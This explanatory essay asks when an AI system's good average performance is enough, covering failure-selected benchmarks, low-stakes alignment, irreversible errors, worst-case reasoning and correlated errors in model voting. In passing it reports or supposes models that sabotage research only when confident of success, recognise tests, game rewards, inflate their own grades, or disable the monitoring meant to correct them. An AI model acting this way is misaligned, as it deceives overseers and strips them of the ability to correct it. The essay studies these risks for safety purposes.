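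When asked, all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use. After an earlier round of tests, UK AISI warned that its method might not detect a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when confident of success. It called for better ways to search for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

### Building questions from earlier failures

Kelly and colleagues kept a question for their benchmark only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they selected the variants in a similar way with seven models. This produced 315 families of questions. They then removed 64 families because fewer than three of four people had solved the original question, and another 115 because of ambiguities, wrong reference answers or other faults. Checks like these matter because a search for questions that models get wrong will also find questions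 with wrong answer keys.

Requiring consistent answers makes small differences between models easier to see. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points below it when all 16 answers in a family had to be right. Averaged over 18 models, about half of the failed families were due to questions that a model got wrong every time, and half to questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

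The selection makes the questions harder than everyday ones, so the scores are a poor guide to how often users will see errors. The selection could also have been unfair to the models used for it, but 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the questions were finished.

The results also show that the right subset is hard to name. In most families where one of the better models made a mistake, it failed on only one of the four variants. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong answers. So errors are somewhat concentrated by family, but the rule used to write a family was usually broader than whatever caused the failure.

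Human intuition about difficulty is also a poor guide to what models find difficult. Across 19 types of question, the types that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but had little trouble counting objects, which was one of the models' weakest areas. The questions were all chosen to make some model fail, so the correlation may be different for ordinary questions.

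### Many subsets, and the ones nobody named

Naming many subsets leads to false alarms. If testers compare cases with controls in 20 subsets and accept a 5% chance of error in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even when none of the features has any effect. To correct for this, they can divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. The split of 20 to 4 in the earlier example, with a probability of 0.15%, would still count as evidence with 20 comparisons (a threshold of 0.25%) but not with 50 (0.1%). They can also use some of the cases to pick out suspicious subsets and fresh cases to confirm them.

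OpenAI's researchers used the same kind of division to look for misbehaviour that nobody had named. They assumed there were at most ten new types and allowed each a 0.5% chance of going unnoticed. A type that occurs in 0.003% of replies appears about 20 times on average in about 700,000 replies from real use, and has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. They found no new types after the release of GPT-5.4. The conclusion depends on their automated audit noticing anything that appears ten times, and the only direct evidence that it does is a retrospective audit that detected calculator hacking. Failures on a much rarer family of inputs could still have gone undetected.

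Published tests become less useful if their questions end up in training data, because a model can then learn the answers without learning the rule behind them. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. Models ranked almost exactly the same on the public questions as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.97. If a later model does much better on the public questions than this relationship predicts, a likely reason is that those questions were in its training data.

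Testers who have a rule and a generator can write new cases for every test, so a model can't memorise the answers. A developer could still train on the generator's output. If the model then handles the whole subset correctly, the training has fixed that problem, but success on the subset is no longer good evidence that the model can handle similar ones. KataGo, for example, still lost to new variations on the ring.

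## When is a good average enough?

Testers can't name every rare subset in advance, so most systems go into use with failures that nobody has found. This is often acceptable, depending on how much harm each failure does. Suppose people use a system a billion times a day and it fails once in a million uses, or about 1,000 times a day. If it suggests words as people type, and each bad suggestion takes a second to correct, all its users together lose about 17 minutes a day. If each failure instead permanently deletes someone's only copy of a document, about 1,000 documents are lost every day.

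If a single failure could be a disaster for everyone, a failure rate of one in a million is far too high. To keep the chance of any such failure in a year below 1%, the rate must be below about one in 37 trillion. By the rule of three, testers would need to run about 110 trillion random tests without a failure to confirm that rate, which is as many uses as the system gets in 300 years.

### Low stakes and constant retraining

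In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of a system's decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Developers can then train the system on the inputs it receives, without anticipating the tricky ones. When the mix of inputs changes, the system does badly for a while and then adapts.

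Suppose the earlier model, which is 99% accurate but always wrong on a subset S, handles a million requests a day and its developers retrain it weekly. If S grows overnight from 0.1% of requests to 50%, the model makes 3.5 million errors on S in the week before the next retraining. At a cent each, those errors cost $35,000. But learning S now lowers the average loss 500 times as much as before, so retraining is much more likely to correct these errors than it was when S was rare.

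Christiano makes the argument precise by measuring how much each decision damages the system's prospects. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the future if the system outputs y at step t and makes good decisions from then on. If y* is the output of a well-behaved system, then choosing y costs Uₜ(y*) − Uₜ(y). The next step starts from the lower value, so these costs add up to the whole gap between the actual outcome and the ideal one. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and k the delay, in steps, before the system has learned from new data. The goal is to keep the total loss to the order of

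ρ·k·√T

For example, if each day's decisions count as one step and developers retrain the system every night, then k is 1. Ignoring constant factors, the total loss after 100 days is at most that of ten worst possible days. After 10,000 days, it is at most that of 100 such days, or 1% of the maximum.

Mathematicians can prove such a bound for *convex* losses, which have no worse local minima for training to get stuck in. Neural network losses are not convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them and considers the experiments so far broadly consistent with this.

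The argument also assumes that developers can tell good decisions from bad ones. Christiano warns that a low-stakes world could still be dangerous if things got worse in a thousand tiny steps that people didn't understand. Retraining would then reinforce whatever looked good to them.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies the low-stakes idea to debate, a training method in which AI systems argue with each other before a judge. Debate might be enough if a few mistakes are acceptable and training continues during use.

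### When an error can't be undone

Christiano's bound is useful only if ρ·k, the damage that can happen before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. For example, limiting the damage to that of ten worst days offers no protection if one bad day could destroy everything.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most guarantees for systems that learn during use share this limitation. They allow any number of costly mistakes as long as the average loss per step tends to zero. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1/100 on the first day, 1/101 on the second, 1/102 on the third, and so on. The average daily risk tends to zero. But the chance of getting through 1,000 days is

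99/100 × 100/101 × … × 1098/1099 = 99/1099

or about 9%, and after 10,000 days it is about 1%. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the daily chances of avoiding catastrophe, and aim for a total risk that comes arbitrarily close to that of a human mentor.

A system that learns only by trial and error can't achieve this, because any untried action might be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to illustrate the difficulty. Some theories avoid the difficulty by comparing a system only with the best it could still do after its past errors. By that standard, a system that has entered Hell counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad.

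Plaut and colleagues let a system ask a mentor what to do, and assume that what is safe for one input is probably safe for similar ones. Even then, in the worst case, a system that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor could always have avoided one. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the extra risk and the rate of questions can both fall to zero.

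For some of these classes, the proof also needs a limit on how much the inputs can concentrate on a small subset. For example, it may assume that no set of inputs ever has more than 100 times its weight under a uniform distribution. A subset with a uniform weight of 0.1% could then make up at most 10% of the inputs at any step.

A mentor helps only if the system asks at the right moment. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls "generalization without room for mistakes" the most fundamental problem in controlling the motivations of advanced AI. Developers need a system to reject catastrophic options, but they can't safely test whether it will by offering it real ones.

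### Christiano and Yudkowsky on unusual inputs

In a 2018 online discussion of Christiano's research, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, expected training to produce mostly the intended behaviour, but with "weird squiggles" like the errors that adversarial examples expose. He didn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He also argued that a powerful system would run into such errors by itself, because any output that achieves its goal is unusual compared with a random output.

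A search can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a system considers a million random plans, and its scoring rule wrongly gives the highest possible score to one plan in a million on average. The system would almost never pick a bad plan at random, but if it picks the plan with the highest score, and no sound plan scores as high, it picks a bad one 63% of the time.

Christiano agreed that a system trained only on normal inputs might do badly on the strange ones that strong optimisation produces. He proposed training it on those inputs as they arise. In the example, the first bad plan would become training data, and the system would learn to score such plans correctly. The main concern is then how much harm the first bad plan does.

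He considered the problem harder when even a few errors are unacceptable, for instance when a model fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. For these cases he hoped to train models that stay well away from anything irreversible, even if that made them very conservative. Earlier that year, he had written that searching for failures might not be enough. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, people who together spend 1,000 times as long as the testers will find about ten failures that the testers missed.

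Christiano didn't claim that a good average is enough when a failure can't be corrected. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether developers could build systems that avoid such failures, and about how much practice they would get. Yudkowsky doubted that they could find a method that would work by the tenth try without the first nine being fatal. Christiano replied that developers could experiment first on smaller systems, whose failures would not be catastrophic. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment methods would keep working, without much extra effort, as AI became more powerful, and he understood Yudkowsky to be arguing that the chance was below 10%.

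Experiments on small systems help only if large systems fail in similar ways. Such experiments wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on an ability only the large system has, such as disabling its own monitoring.

### When nothing is looking for the bad case

A worst-case standard can also be too strict. The network that distinguished two spheres with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ would never err on random points in practice, even though anyone who knew its parameters could write down a point it misclassifies. Rejecting it for that reason makes sense only if someone might supply such a point.

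Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, separates several reasons for assuming the worst that he thinks people often confuse. One is that something is optimising against you. Another is that most of the possibilities are bad, so even an indifferent process will probably pick a bad one. In the second case, the proportion of bad possibilities determines the risk.

Suppose a system can fail in ten equally likely ways and its developers fix nine. The failure rate falls by 90% if failures happen by chance, but an attacker who searches for failures can still use the tenth, so the fixes may only delay the attack.

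Shlegeris applies the distinction to the training of AI models and admits having mixed up the two cases. A dangerous model would look for gaps in its developers' safeguards, so closing only some of them achieves little. But training isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model. If a few possible models would pass all the tests and then cause a disaster, the risk depends on how likely training is to produce one of them, not on whether they exist.

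Some of the other reasons on his list are about where to direct effort. Cryptographers assume that someone is reading every message, without needing to believe it, because a method that works under this assumption also works when nobody is. People may also want to rule out many unlikely failures one by one, because their probabilities add up. If a hundred independent failures each have a probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one is about 10%.

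Christiano's worst-case standard covers failures in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal, but not those in which it is merely confused. He thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate failures from confusion in the worst case, although they can still be disastrous when the stakes are high.

### What voting can't correct

Developers can reduce the number of errors by running a model several times and taking the majority answer. This works very well if the model's errors are independent across runs. Suppose the 99% accurate model errs independently on ordinary inputs but is always wrong on S, which has a weight of 0.1%. Taking the majority of three answers cuts the error rate outside S from about 0.9% to 0.024% and raises the overall accuracy to almost 99.9%. But all the errors on S remain, and their share of the model's errors rises from 10% to about 80%.

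The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that the majority in such votes is almost certainly right if the group is large, its members err independently, and each is right more than half the time. But voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts and methods (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). For example, jurors may be right in most trials but more likely wrong than right when a lying witness seems honest. In those trials, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves more generally that a shared cause of error leaves a minimum error rate that adding voters cannot remove if and only if it can make them more likely to be wrong than right.

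Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how much voting can achieve when this doesn't happen. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs, with enough disks to require more than a million moves. A language model proposed each move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and has only one plausible wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

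1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99% and k at 4, this leaves about one error in 100 million moves, so a million moves have about a 99% chance of containing none. But if the model is right only 10% of the time on one particular move, voting lowers its chance of getting that move right to about 0.015%, and the whole run almost certainly fails. Meyerson and colleagues state that voting requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. They also discard answers with signs of trouble, such as a faulty format, partly to reduce shared errors.

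Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

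In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. (The weaker models among the 15 also pull the vote down.)

A method that picks one of several models' answers will fail on any question that all the models get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. The true rate of shared failure could be lower than 5.2%, because 17 is a small number and a faulty answer key would also make every model fail.

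Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models in a group are wrong together. Suppose each of three models is wrong on half the questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. These conditions allow all three to be wrong on 1/8 of the questions if they err independently, on 1/4 if the number of wrong models is always odd, and on none if that number is always even.

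Developers can account for measured correlations between models' errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to votes from 28 language models, and uses it to choose how large a majority to require when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. The rule can still fail on a subset of inputs that those votes didn't cover.

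Shared errors also change who is harmed. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had decided independently. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant whom one model underrates is much less likely to find a firm that disagrees.

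Errors can also cluster in time. A system that fails 1,000 times a day on average could work perfectly for 1,000 days and then fail a million times in one day, when an event makes a rare kind of request common. That day would overwhelm a support team that can handle 1,000 complaints a day.

### Five conditions

Whether a good average is enough depends mainly on five conditions.

| Condition | An average is more likely to be enough if | It is less likely to be enough if |
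|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | it is tiny compared with the total benefit | it could outweigh the total benefit |
| Reversibility | people can repair the damage | the damage is permanent |
| Selection | inputs arrive regardless of whether the system fails on them | an attacker, a search or a training process favours failures |
| Weight of the subset | it changes slowly compared with retraining | it can jump before anyone retrains the system |
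| Detection | users or checks notice errors | errors look like successes |

A model that grades its own essays can fail the last three conditions even if no single grade matters much. If developers train it to write essays that it grades highly, training selects for the essays it overrates. Its own essays may have been rare when the developers validated its grades, but they are now all it grades. Nobody will notice the inflated grades unless someone other than the model checks them.

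Developers can change some of these conditions without lowering the failure rate. If the system that deletes documents by mistake keeps them recoverable for 30 days, its 1,000 daily failures become an inconvenience for everyone who notices in time. Other changes can make failures more harmful. A model that drafts emails for people to check may have the same error rate after its developers let it send them, but nobody can correct a mistake before it goes out.
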